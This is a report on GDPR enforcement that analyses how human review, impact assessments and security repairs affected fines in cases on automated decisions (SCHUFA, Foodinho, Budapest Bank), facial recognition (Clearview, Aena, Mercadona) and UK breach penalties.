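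### The SCHUFA ruling

Companies could once easily avoid Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by splitting the work between two firms. One firm calculated a score, the other firm's employee made the formal decision, and neither accepted that Article 22 applied to it. The Court of Justice closed most of this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency (C-634/21).

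A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as business secrets. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act, and the applicant went to court.

The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court reasoned that the lender could not explain the score, and that if only the lender's final step counted, the agency, which could explain it, would have no duty to do so under the rules on automated decisions.

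The judgment concerned credit, but authorities quickly applied it to AI. On the same day, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information told companies in *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) that automated proposals must not play a decisive role. Suppose a recruitment firm's software scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and an employer rejects everyone below 60 without opening their files. Even if a manager signs every rejection letter, the software has made the decisions. After SCHUFA, the recruitment firm may be responsible for them as well as the employer.

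The exceptions still have some force, for example in Austria. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, the credit agency KSV1870 could not show consent, contractual need or legal authorisation for its scoring. The energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft had more success with the contract exception. It argued that checking 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month by hand, at half an hour each, would take about 18 full-time employees.

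That figure fits the lower end of the range, and 10,000 applications would need closer to 30 people. But the supplier would need far fewer people for the review that Article 22(3) requires. If it refused a fifth of 6,000 applicants and a quarter of those refused objected, it would have 300 cases a month to review. At half an hour each, they would take 150 hours, which is less than one full-time job.

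### Real review and rubber-stamping

Under guidelines that the EDPB endorsed in 2018, token involvement does not count as human review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A clerk who sees only the score and can only confirm it meets neither condition.

The most concrete official description of adequate review comes from an Italian order against the delivery company Foodinho. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) required the company to train its reviewers properly and let them disregard the algorithm's output, so that they would not rely on it automatically. It also required regular checks on whether the algorithm's results were correct, which the company had to start within 60 days and finish in the following 90.

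Reviewers need time as well as training and formal authority. Someone who handles 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, barely enough to read a credit file. Reviewers also need facts that the software did not have. An applicant may know that a debt on file belongs to someone with the same name, but the reviewer can correct the mistake only if the process lets the applicant say so.

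Records of overturned decisions are useful evidence, but they can be ambiguous. If reviewers have upheld all of 5,000 refusals, either the software is almost never wrong or nobody is really checking. A company could find out which by adding some refusals it knows are mistaken and counting how many the reviewers catch. A high catch rate would also be evidence that the review works in practice.

### Refused credit cards in Hamburg and Berlin

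In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a €492,000 fine against a finance company whose algorithms had refused credit cards to customers with good credit ratings. No person was involved in the refusals, according to the authority's notice, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025). When the customers asked why they had been refused, the company did not meet its legal duties to inform them and give them access to their data.

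The authority's public complaint was about the explanations. It did not say that the company had no right to automate the decisions or that a person should have checked each refusal. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the authority, said that an organisation whose software decides about people must be able to explain the main reasons in an understandable way.

During the investigation and the fine proceedings, the company made considerable efforts to improve how it handled the rights of people affected by automated decisions, and it cooperated fully. The authority treated this as "considerably" mitigating but did not publish the size of the reduction. The fine would otherwise have been €656,000 if the reduction was a quarter, or €984,000 if it was half. The company accepted the fine.

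This is the clearest case of a safeguard lowering a fine for automated decisions, but the safeguard was a repair the company made to its process under the authority's scrutiny. The company's cooperation also counted in its favor, so the notice does not show how much the better process alone lowered the fine.

A Berlin case from May 2023 is very similar. According to CMS's Enforcement Tracker database, the Berlin authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 after software rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit history and a high income. The customer had asked for the reasons and complained to the authority. The provisions infringed included Article 22(3), as well as the right to information about the logic of an automated decision and the principle of transparency.

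In both cities, the customers looked creditworthy on paper. An employee with access to their files might well have noticed that the refusals were odd and corrected them, or at least found out why the software had made them. A capable reviewer also helps a company meet its duty to give reasons, because the company can't explain a decision to a customer if nobody on its staff understands it.

### Foodinho's first fine

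Foodinho is the Italian company behind the Glovo delivery service, and it uses a platform owned by its Spanish parent. It has received two fines over how that platform manages its couriers, known as riders.

The platform gave each rider an "excellence score". Riders with high scores could book delivery slots first, and those with low scores chose from what was left. According to Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, work during busy hours and productivity each made up 35 percent of the score, customers' ratings 15 percent, completed orders 10 percent, and ratings from shops and restaurants 5 percent. A separate system called Jarvis assigned the orders.

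Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* summarises the first decision, which fined Foodinho €2.6 million in June 2021. The authority accepted that the company could automate these decisions because they were necessary for its contracts with the riders. But it found that Foodinho had infringed Article 22(3) by providing no suitable safeguards, and in particular no right to human intervention or to contest a decision.

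The same decision covered many other failings, including vague information, excessive storage periods, wide staff access to riders' data and a missing impact assessment. The authority imposed a single fine, so the amount attributable to the missing human review is unknown. It also ordered Foodinho to introduce the review, check the algorithms for errors, and prevent misuse of customer feedback.

### Foodinho's second fine

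In October 2022 a rider died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery. Two days later his account received a message saying it had been deactivated. Foodinho explained that an employee had disabled the account by hand to stop others from using it, and that the system had then sent a standard message in error. The platform's list of reasons for closing an account did not include a rider's death, so the employee had chosen "other".

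The press coverage led to a new investigation. Inspectors learned that Foodinho had deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy in 2022 and blocked 53,861. The platform had 36,545 active riders that year, so many of them were probably blocked more than once.

Foodinho's staff had some involvement in decisions about riders. When the company suspected fraud, it suspended the rider's account and gave the rider six days to reply, and its operations team then assessed the reply. After an automatic block over an expired document or undeposited cash, staff checked what the rider sent in and could lift the block. Riders who disagreed with their customer ratings could contact a support team. Foodinho also submitted an expert report, which it said showed that activating or deactivating an account always required manual intervention.

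These arrangements had obvious weaknesses. A rider suspended for six days loses six days' work even if the review ends in their favour. Riders could not see which order or customer a bad rating came from, so they could complain only in general terms.

The authority concluded that the excellence score, the assignment of orders, the blocking of accounts and some of the deactivations were all automated decisions under Article 22. It found that the operators had made no significant contribution to those deactivations. Foodinho had again failed to provide the safeguards in Article 22(3).

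The expert report also backfired on Foodinho. The company had said that it did not deactivate riders in Italy for handing back orders, although its software included that reason. The data behind the report showed that staff had recorded it for some deactivations. Italian law forbids platforms to exclude riders for declining work, so the authority found a further infringement.

The authority fined Foodinho €5 million for infringements that included the lack of safeguards. It also counted against the company the harm to riders from processing without proper precautions, and the 2021 decision, after which Foodinho had made no significant change to how it handled riders' data. In Florence, customer ratings now made up 33 percent of the excellence score, more than twice the share reported for 2021, even though the earlier order had told Foodinho to guard against misuse of feedback.

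Foodinho told the authority that it had not known about a fixed rating the platform gave riders, or about some transfers of their data to other companies. The authority called this gross negligence, because anyone who uses such complex technology must check what it does. A company that buys its AI system, or receives it from a parent company as Foodinho did, should not expect leniency for failing to check it.

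The only mitigating factor was Foodinho's willingness to make some changes and plan others, which reduced the harm to riders in limited respects. For example, it had removed the fixed rating in January 2024. The authority did not say how much this reduced the fine.

Even without figures, the authority clearly did not start from a low amount. It rated the infringements as highly serious, and €5 million is a quarter of the €20 million maximum for companies with turnover up to €500 million. However, the second decision also covered an unlawful facial recognition system and location tracking, so the increase from €2.6 million does not measure the penalty for ignoring the first order on human review.

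The only reduction of known size came from Italian settlement law, not from safeguards. The law let Foodinho settle by paying half the fine, as it had allowed OpenAI to do. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, Foodinho said it would not contest the order and would pay the reduced sum, which would be €2.5 million. It also received another 90 days to make the required changes.

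### Budapest Bank: reviewers who did not help

Budapest Bank used software that analysed its recorded customer service calls every night. It searched for keywords, estimated the caller's emotional state and ranked customers by how dissatisfied they seemed. In February 2022 Hungary's data protection authority, the NAIH, fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000). This was still the country's largest GDPR fine as of May 2026, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026).

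NAIH's *Report of the Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság on its activities* (2022) describes senior employees who reviewed the software's results and decided which customers to call back. A decision to call someone unnecessarily did that customer little harm. The authority objected mainly to the earlier analysis, in which the software assessed people's emotions without their being told.

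The bank had also written an impact assessment, which correctly identified the processing as high-risk because the software could profile people and might affect them legally. But neither this document nor the bank's assessment of its legitimate interests offered real solutions to those risks. The bank's privacy documents stated that customers could exercise all their rights, but the bank had known for years that it did not inform callers properly or let them object. It had left this unfixed because it had decided that it could not solve the problem.

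EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the notice of the decision on the board's website, describes the measures as existing only on paper. The bank gave a weak reason for not telling callers about the AI. According to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), a law firm's article, the bank said that mentioning it would make the introduction to calls too long.

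The impact assessment could not count in the bank's favor as a safeguard because it had changed nothing. It also meant the bank could not plead ignorance, much as ignored internal warnings can suggest intent. An honest assessment helps a company only if the company acts on the result. The bank could have dropped the emotion analysis and kept the keyword search, or asked callers for consent, which the NAIH considered the only possible legal basis.

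Lawyers disagree with the authority about whether the bank's use of reviewers kept the system outside Article 22. The bank had concluded in its assessment that there was no automated decision-making. According to Lewis Silkin, the authority replied that it was enough for the software to contribute to the decision. Lewis Silkin found this hard to reconcile with the word "solely" in Article 22.

This is a good objection. Even under SCHUFA, decided almost two years later, an automated score counts as a decision only if someone draws strongly on it, and merely contributing is not enough. A late or unwanted phone call is also much less serious than a refused loan. The point may have made little difference to the outcome, because the NAIH did not list Article 22 among the infringed articles. Those it listed concern the legal basis, transparency, the right to object and the duty to build in data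 protection.

A court later upheld the decision, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). The authority's summaries don't explain the amount, and the fine came before the EDPB's common method, so we cannot tell whether the authority gave the bank credit for its reviewers. Neither summary mentions any.

### Has human review ever lowered a fine?

The table compares the four main decisions. In each case, the safeguard problems formed part of the infringement.

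| Decision | Safeguards the company had | Why they fell short | Other effect on the fine | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foodinho, 2021: €2.6 million | None that satisfied Article 22(3) | Riders could not obtain human review or contest decisions | No factors in the summary | None mentioned |
| Budapest Bank, 2022: about €650,000 | Staff chose whom to call, and a written impact assessment | Neither dealt with the risks to callers | No factors in the summaries | None mentioned |
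| Foodinho, 2024: €5 million | Time to reply, and staff review of some cases | Staff made no significant contribution to some deactivations | Harm without proper safeguards and the earlier decision raised it | Some, for limited changes |
| Hamburg finance company, 2025: €492,000 | A process for answering customers | Customers did not receive adequate reasons | Repairs and cooperation lowered it | Considerable, but no figure |

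No authority in these cases reduced a fine because a person was already reviewing the software's decisions. Article 22(3) makes review on request compulsory, so under the EDPB's method a company that offers it is only meeting its legal obligation. Some authority may have reduced a fine for this reason in an unpublished decision, but if the practice were common, it would probably have appeared in at least one of these cases.

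The Dutch fine on Uber supports the same conclusion, since the reason for it was the missing human decision. Uber's very large turnover probably explains most of the difference between its fine and Foodinho's €5 million.

The benefits of good review are hard to see in lists of fines, however. Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 card applications in a month, 30 of them by mistake. If reviewers find 25 of the mistakes and issue the cards, those 25 customers have no reason to complain. If the reviewers really decide every case, Article 22 does not apply to the bank. Nobody publishes a decision about a bank that did not break the rule, so the published cases are mostly those in which review failed or never existed.

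Human review can therefore save a company the whole fine, or at least the part for automated decisions, but it cannot make up for a different infringement. More reviewers at Budapest Bank would still have worked from recordings that the software had analysed without a legal basis, and a reviewer in Hamburg would have helped only if customers had also received proper reasons.

A company could argue in one situation that its review should reduce its fine. Suppose a lender may lawfully automate its decisions under the contract exception and has to offer review only to applicants who ask for it. It voluntarily has a trained employee check every refusal before sending it. The authority then finds that the lender's privacy notice was incomplete and decides to fine it for that.

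The extra checks go beyond Article 22(3) and protected the same applicants who received the incomplete notice. They should count in the lender's favour, either as a measure "above and beyond" its duties or because fewer people suffered harm. The authority could object that Article 83(2)(d) refers only to data protection by design and security, but this objection is weak because human review can be part of a system's design. A stronger objection, as the EDPB's hospital example suggests, is that checking refusals does not fix an incomplete notice.

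## Facial recognition: safeguards around an unlawful use

Adding reviewers would not have made Budapest Bank's emotion analysis lawful, and facial recognition raises the same problem more often. A company can encrypt its customers' face data, restrict access to them and delete them on time, and still have had no right to collect them. These measures may spare it a separate charge of inadequate security, but they do little about the charge of unlawful collection. Assessing beforehand whether it needs the technology and giving people another way to get the service matter more.

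### Why faces get special protection

Article 9 GDPR prohibits organisations from using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. The exceptions most relevant here are the person's explicit consent and a law that serves a substantial public interest. The legal office of the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, has pointed out that such a law must itself contain suitable safeguards. An organisation also needs a legal ground under Article 6.

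A photograph becomes biometric data only when software measures the face in it and turns the measurements into a template, a numerical code it can compare with others. People can change a stolen password but not their face, and a camera can capture a face from across the street without the person noticing.

Using biometric data without a legal exception falls in the upper tier of fines. If a shop scans 5,000 customers in a week without an exception, but encrypts the templates and deletes each one within a second, the authority would have little reason to add a charge for poor security and might find that the customers suffered less damage. But the scanning is still unlawful, and under the degree of responsibility factor, security that merely meets the legal standard normally neither raises nor lowers the fine.

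### Five fines on Clearview

Clearview AI copies photographs of faces from websites and social media, turns each one into a biometric code and sells searches of the resulting database to police forces and other agencies. According to Hunton's *Dutch regulator fines Clearview AI 30.5 million euros*, the database held more than 30 billion photographs. Several of the fines followed complaints privacy groups filed in May 2021, according to DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025).

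| Country | Year | Fine | Orders and further penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Order to delete the data |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million | Enforcement notice, under appeal with the fine |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | Order to delete the data |
| France | 2022 | €20 million | €100,000 a day for ignoring an order, of which the authority claimed €5.2 million in 2023 |
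| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | Up to €5.1 million for ignoring orders |

The Dutch authority found that Clearview had no legal basis for using the data of people in the Netherlands, according to EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) describes the British case as being about scraping people's images into a database that any customer could search. Security was not the main issue in either case, and tighter access controls would have made little difference because Clearview's business was selling access to the database.

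Clearview also did almost nothing that the authorities could count in its favor. The French authority treated its lack of cooperation as a separate infringement, because the company had only partly answered a questionnaire and had ignored a formal notice to comply. The Dutch authority found that Clearview had not stopped its violations after the investigation and added an order to stop, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

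A company with an unlawful database has to delete the data, which is more drastic than fixing a security flaw and continuing to operate. Clearview has argued in the British case that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If that is true, the order threatens the company far more than the £7.5 million fine does.

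### The British appeal

The United Kingdom is the only one of the five countries where the courts are still considering the fine. Clearview argued that the Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction over it, and the First-tier Tribunal agreed in October 2023. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that Clearview's work related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that selling to foreign police and government agencies did not exempt the company from UK law.

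The Upper Tribunal did not decide whether the fine should stand (RPC, *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection*, 2026). It sent that question back to the First-tier Tribunal, and in December 2025 it allowed Clearview to appeal.

*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. Clearview denied that its technology monitors behaviour. The campaign group Privacy International intervened to argue that serving foreign police gives no exemption. The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December. Even if Clearview loses, the First-tier Tribunal will still have to examine the fine. No court has considered whether the amount was right in the more than four years since the Commissioner imposed it.

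### What Aena's assessments lacked

Unlike Clearview, the Spanish airport operator Aena asked passengers for consent to facial recognition, let them show their documents instead, and consulted the AEPD twice. It tested the system at three airports from 2019, with more than 62,000 registered users, and introduced it at eight in October 2023. Passengers could use it at security, bag drop and boarding. In November 2025 the AEPD announced a fine of €10,043,002 against Aena.

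Spain's official gazette confirms the amount. The AEPD's *Resolución de 4 de marzo de 2026* (2026) cites only an infringement of Article 35, the duty to write an impact assessment. CMS lists the fine as Spain's largest under the GDPR, just ahead of Google's €10 million fine.

Aena had written assessments, but the AEPD found them inadequate. The main problem was that Aena had not shown why it needed facial recognition when QR codes, digital boarding passes or document scans might be enough, according to Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program*. PPC Land's *Spain's AENA receives €1.8 million fine for airport facial recognition failures* gives the wrong amount but has the most detail on the assessments. The AEPD had suggested contactless reading of identity cards. Aena replied that this would identify passengers equally well but would not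 speed up the queues.

If an identity card is enough to identify a passenger, as that reply implies, only the time saved could justify collecting faces, and Aena had to show that it was worth the risk. The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025) reports that the system also kept all the information on passengers' identity documents and boarding passes, which is more than a manual check needs.

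The AEPD found smaller gaps too. The assessments did not identify which risks lacked adequate safeguards, or set out who would review them and how often. Aena had relied entirely on GESTIONA, a risk tool that the AEPD provides. Some documents Aena produced during the investigation differed from those it had used while the system was running.

Aena (2025) called the duty a formal one and said it had completed the assessments before each programme began. It stressed that passengers had consented and that no data had leaked, and said it would go to court. The lack of a leak should count when an authority judges the damage people suffered, but it does not show that the assessments were adequate, because they are meant to address risks before harm occurs. Consent does not answer the charge either, since Article 35 applies to high-risk uses even when they have a legal basis.

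Aena's best argument is that it should be judged by the standards of the time, which developed considerably between 2019 and 2024. This may excuse some missing detail about risks. It is less convincing on necessity, which Article 35 has expressly required companies to assess since 2018. Aena also acknowledged in January 2020 that the project was high-risk and, according to the AEPD, did not correct the shortcomings identified in its consultations.

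The size of the fine is harder to judge, because €10 million is a lot for a paperwork failure but far below the most the AEPD could have imposed. The fine is €43,002 above the lower tier's fixed maximum, so the AEPD must have based the maximum on turnover. With revenue of about €5.8 billion in 2024, Aena could have faced a fine of up to roughly €116 million, and it received about 9 percent of that. Under the EDPB's method, a starting amount that low would suit an infringement of low seriousness.

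The AEPD also suspended Aena's biometric processing until Aena completes a valid assessment, according to the agency's *Memoria Anual 2025*. Aena had stopped using the system in June 2024 but wants to restart it as soon as possible, so a valid assessment now matters more to it than any reduction in the fine.

### Mercadona's cameras

For several months, the Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona ran facial recognition in 48 shops to detect people with convictions or restraining orders, such as for assaulting an employee. To find them, the cameras scanned everyone who came in, including children, according to Hunton's *Spanish DPA fines supermarket chain 2520000 EUR*.

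The AEPD fined Mercadona €3,150,000 in July 2021, and Spain's discount for early payment reduced the fine to €2,520,000. Enforcement Tracker lists infringements of seven GDPR articles, including those on legal basis, biometric data, data protection by design and impact assessments. According to the National Law Review, Mercadona had written an impact assessment, but it left out the risks to its employees, who passed the cameras every working day.

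A more thorough assessment could have shown Mercadona, before it installed the cameras, that it had no legal basis for facial recognition, though it would not have provided one. A shop with ten banned customers and 2,000 visitors a day cannot rely on consent to scan everyone's faces, because the ten would refuse. After an honest assessment, Mercadona should have dropped the plan or given its security guards photographs of the banned customers instead.

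Mercadona paid a quarter of what the AEPD demanded from Aena, although Mercadona is the larger company and its infringements were worse. The AEPD decided Mercadona's case two years before the EDPB finalised its method for calculating fines, which may explain part of the difference. So the two amounts are a poor guide to how much larger the fine is for an unlawful use than for a badly prepared one. In a small 2025 case, the AEPD fined a gym €4,000 for using fingerprints without an exception that allowed it and €2,000 for not doing the required assessment.

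### Safeguards that make a use lawful

Consent is often valid only because people who refuse have an alternative. The International University of Valencia gave students no alternative to being monitored by two cameras and facial recognition software during remote exams. The AEPD fined it €300,000 for using biometric data without a legal exception allowing it, and €350,000 because less invasive ways of preventing cheating existed. The regulator considered that such monitoring would need a specific law.

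El Cronista's *Multan con más de 90.000 euros a una cadena de gimnasios* reports that Sidecu, a Spanish gym chain, received fines of €160,000 after making facial recognition the only way into its gyms. One of the main objections was that members had no choice. Accepting membership cards as well would have removed that objection, but encrypting the members' facial templates would not have.

Offering passengers an alternative to facial recognition is not always enough, as Aena found. In May 2024, the EU's data protection authorities examined the technology's use at airports in the EDPB's *Opinion 11/2024*. According to Chambers, passengers must be able to refuse without disadvantage, cameras must not scan people who have not consented, and the rules on necessity and proportionality apply even to those who have consented.

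The opinion also complicates the distinction between making a use lawful and making it safer, because some security measures do both. The authorities accepted that a system could comply if each passenger's template stays on the passenger's own phone, or in a central database where only the passenger's key can unlock it. They rejected central storage where the airport or airline holds the keys. An airport that holds the keys could therefore be breaking the law even if it spends far more on security than one that might comply by leaving the templates on passengers' phones.

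The AEPD has become somewhat more open to biometric access control. ECIJA's *New AEPD legal report on the use of biometrics for access control* (2025) describes a report in which the agency accepted that such systems can be valid in some settings, if they are proportionate and have stronger security. The AEPD still expects an impact assessment to show the need in each case.

A company planning such a system therefore has reason to compare it with a QR code before paying for cameras and their security. The comparison might take a consultant two weeks. If it shows that the code works nearly as well, the company avoids those costs and the risk of a fine.

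### What unpaid fines tell other companies

Clearview has probably paid none of its European fines. According to an August 2025 update to *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection* (Werner, 2024), an article on the website of the auditing firm BABL AI, the Dutch fine was still unpaid and the extra €5.1 million was accruing. No authority appears to have announced a payment since. The British fine cannot be enforced until the appeals end.

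JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024) reports that Clearview can no longer appeal the Dutch fine because it did not object to the decision. Clearview's chief legal officer called the decision unlawful and unenforceable, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. The decision is probably lawful, but so far it has been unenforceable in practice, because an authority has trouble collecting from a company with no office or bank account in Europe.

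These fines provide very little evidence of how much weight enforcers give safeguards. Three of them are exactly €20 million, the fixed maximum for one upper-tier infringement. The Dutch fine is higher, which suggests it covers several infringements with separate maximums. If Clearview's turnover is below €50 million, the authorities gave it little or no reduction for its size. Clearview did not answer the French notice or contest the Dutch decision, so those authorities had few claims about safeguards to weigh.

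The unpaid fines might lead a foreign developer with no European assets to conclude that it can ignore both the safeguards and the fine. Mercadona, whose shops are in Spain and which paid early, and Aena, which runs Spanish airports, do not have that option. Their cases are much better evidence for a company with European premises and customers, although the AEPD has refused to release Aena's full case file because it describes security measures and exploitable weaknesses.

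Clearview's potential customers in Europe also face legal risk. Aleid Wolfsen, who chairs the Dutch authority, said that using Clearview's services is illegal. A Dutch company that bought them could not cite its own careful access controls as a defense, since every search would draw on an unlawful database. It would need to check where the supplier got its facial images before signing the contract.

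The Dutch authority has also considered holding Clearview's directors personally liable, and privacy groups have filed criminal complaints against facial recognition companies. Enforcers may find it easier to act against a director who wants to travel to Europe than to collect money from the company.

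## British penalty notices: reductions in pounds

Data protection authorities in the EU rarely reveal how much a safeguard or a repair changed a fine, but the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) sometimes does. In two penalty notices from 2025, it gave the fine after each step of the calculation. In both cases, repairing the damage and settling reduced the fine more than the company's existing security did.

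These notices concern stolen data, not AI. They are most useful to an AI company if hackers steal its users' conversations, because the same security rules apply. They are less useful for cases involving a chatbot without age checks or software that suspends drivers' accounts, where the safeguards and the harm differ. However, the UK GDPR has the same list of factors in Article 83(2), so any company can see which kinds of conduct the ICO rewarded. The percentages come from very few cases, and the ICO is not bound by its earlier decisions.

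### The ICO's fining guidance

The ICO published its *Data Protection Fining Guidance* in March 2024 to replace a 2018 policy. Its five steps cover seriousness, turnover, the starting amount, aggravating and mitigating factors, and a final check. The JD Supra article *UK ICO Unveils New Fine Calculation* describes them as in line with the EDPB's method. Both methods use the same seriousness bands and the same percentages of turnover to set the maximum fine. The ICO's fixed maximums are £17.5 million for the upper tier and £8.7 million for the lower one.

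The ICO is as strict as the EDPB about existing safeguards, and gives credit only if the company went "over and above" its obligations. It also considers the company's size and resources, while the EDPB refers to the size of the processing. A large company running a small chatbot might therefore face a higher standard in Britain.

Like the EDPB, the ICO prefers repairs made before the company knows of an investigation. But the ICO is more generous when the law requires a company to report a data breach, because repairs made after the report can still lower the fine. For example, if an AI company reports a leak on Monday and helps its users change their passwords on Wednesday, that help could still lower its fine.

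Cooperation can also lower a British fine if it lets the ICO finish its work significantly faster, even if it doesn't reduce harm to anyone. Voluntarily reporting a cyberattack to another body, such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and following its advice can lower the fine too.

The guidance allows the ICO to give more weight to high-risk processing, such as processing that involves new technology, automated decisions or biometric data. The ICO could therefore set a higher starting amount for an AI company before considering its safeguards. The ICO's discounts for size are slightly smaller than the EDPB's in most turnover bands. For a turnover between £100 million and £250 million, for example, the ICO can reduce the fine to between 20 and 50 percent of the starting amount, compared with 15 to 50 percent in the EDPB's equivalent band in euros.

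Settlement is not one of the five steps. The ICO deducts it at the end, in return for the company's agreement not to appeal.

### Proposed and final fines

Before fining a company, the ICO sends it a notice of intent with a proposed amount, and the company can respond. In all three 2025 cases, the final fine was much lower.

| Company | Proposed fine | Final fine | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Computer Software | £6,090,000 | £3,076,320 | 49% |
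| 23andMe | £4,593,750 | £2,310,000 | 50% |
| Capita | £45,000,000 | £14,000,000 | 69% |

The ICO's 2020 fines of £20 million for British Airways and £18.4 million for the hotel group Marriott are a poor guide to the value of safeguards. They predate the current guidance, and the ICO made concessions for the pandemic's effect on the two industries. Capita argued that its own proposed fine was disproportionately severe by comparison, but the ICO declined to compare the cases in detail, partly because of those concessions.

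Finances were also important in the case of 23andMe, an American genetic testing company. Hackers used passwords stolen from other websites to get into customers' accounts and access the data of 155,592 people in the UK. According to the ICO's *23andMe fined for failing to protect UK users' genetic data* (2025), the attack began in April 2023. The company looked into isolated unauthorised activity in July, and dismissed a claim of mass data theft as a hoax in August. It began a full investigation only in October, when an employee found the data advertised for sale on Reddit.

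After the breach, 23andMe made customers use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Lewis Silkin's *ICO fines 23andMe £2.3 million* (2025) concludes that this came too late to mitigate the ICO's findings. The ICO accepted that the company's improvements had ended the infringements by the end of 2024, but the company was legally required to end them.

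The ICO proposed its fine on 4 March 2025, and 23andMe filed for bankruptcy protection on 23 March. The company's cash had fallen from $216 million to $79 million in the last nine months of 2024. It argued that a fine would use up money that could compensate customers who were suing it. The ICO still fined the company but took its worsened finances into account when setting the amount (*Penalty Notice*, 2025). Those finances were probably the main reason for the reduction, since the calculation has no settlement stage.

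### Advanced's partial protection

Advanced supplied software to the National Health Service (NHS) and other care providers. In August 2022 hackers logged in to one of its systems with a valid username and password. About five and a half hours later, they probably used a known flaw called Zerologon to gain administrator rights. They copied data about 79,404 people, including details for entering the homes of 890 of them, and then ran ransomware. Some customers could not use their software for more than nine months.

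According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), Advanced scanned its corporate network for weaknesses but not its health network. Microsoft had released a fix in August 2020 for Zerologon, a flaw with the highest possible severity score, but there was no sign that Advanced had checked whether the fix was in place on the health network.

Advanced used multi-factor authentication for two of its health products, Adastra and Carenotes, but had not extended it to all of them. It said its customers had been reluctant to adopt it, but had no evidence of this from before the attack. The ICO held that reluctance would not have been an acceptable reason anyway, given how sensitive the data were. It would probably also reject this reason from an AI supplier that left out a basic safeguard because its clients found it inconvenient.

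The table follows the fine from the proposed amount to the final one.

| Change | Reduction | Fine afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed amount | | £6,090,000 |
| Seriousness lowered from 70% to 65% of the maximum | £435,000 | £5,655,000 |
| 20% off for turnover and the limited part of the business involved | £1,131,000 | £4,524,000 |
| 15% off for repairs and for reporting to other bodies | £678,600 | £3,845,400 |
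| 20% off for settlement | £769,080 | £3,076,320 |

The ICO lowered the seriousness rating mainly because there was no evidence of actual harm, slightly fewer people were affected than it had thought, and almost half of them had lost no health data or other specially protected data. It also considered the multi-factor authentication on the two products, although this had not kept the hackers out. The ICO did not specify how much of the five-percentage-point reduction was due to each reason. Advanced therefore received a reduction of at most £435,000 for the authentication, and probably much less.

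The ICO treated Advanced's degree of responsibility as an aggravating factor because the company's security failings were basic and its size and experience raised the standard expected of it. But the ICO did not increase the fine for this, reasoning that the seriousness rating already reflected the same failings. This avoided the double counting that is hard to rule out in the Italian decision on ChatGPT.

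Advanced's response to the attack reduced its fine more than its existing safeguards did. It isolated the health network, notified every customer within 24 hours, assigned 18 people to rebuild the systems, and gave customers template letters with advice for the people affected. It also reported the attack to the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. Advanced put the total cost of its response at more than £21 million, so the reduction came to about three pence for each pound spent. That reduction alone would not justify the spending, but Advanced had to restore its service anyway to keep its customers.

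The ICO's notice of intent included no reduction for repairs. The ICO granted the 15 percent reduction after Advanced responded, which suggests that a company should document its repairs in detail and argue that they merit a reduction.

The ICO's public announcement, *Software provider fined £3m following 2022 ransomware attack* (2025), attributes the lower fine to several factors, including Advanced's work with the NHS and the security agencies. It omits the largest reduction, which was for turnover and the part of the business involved.

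### Capita's 58-hour delay

Capita runs services for companies and public bodies, including pension administration. At 07:52 on 22 March 2023, a malicious file reached an employee's computer. Capita's monitoring software detected it and raised an alert of the second-highest priority at 08:00. The company aimed to respond to such alerts within an hour. By 12:21 the hacker was using an administrator account.

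Capita's staff did not isolate the computer until 18:07 on 24 March, 58 hours after the alert. By then the hacker had gained access to other parts of the network. The hacker copied almost a terabyte of data on 29 and 30 March, including records of more than 6.6 million people, and deployed ransomware on 31 March.

The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) for Capita shows that the company had a safeguard on paper for nearly every stage of this attack.

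| Safeguard | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Response to alerts | A target of answering 95% of high-priority alerts within an hour | Under 30% answered in time in each month from November 2022 |
| Security staff | A security operations centre, which Capita also sold to clients as a service | One analyst per shift, where three would be typical |
| Penetration tests, in which experts try to break in | 139 tests in a year | No tests of the systems the attack affected |
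| Follow-up of test results | Reports had to go to a central security office | Each business unit managed its own results |
| Administrator accounts | Quarterly reviews of who had them | No adequate limits on where they could log in |

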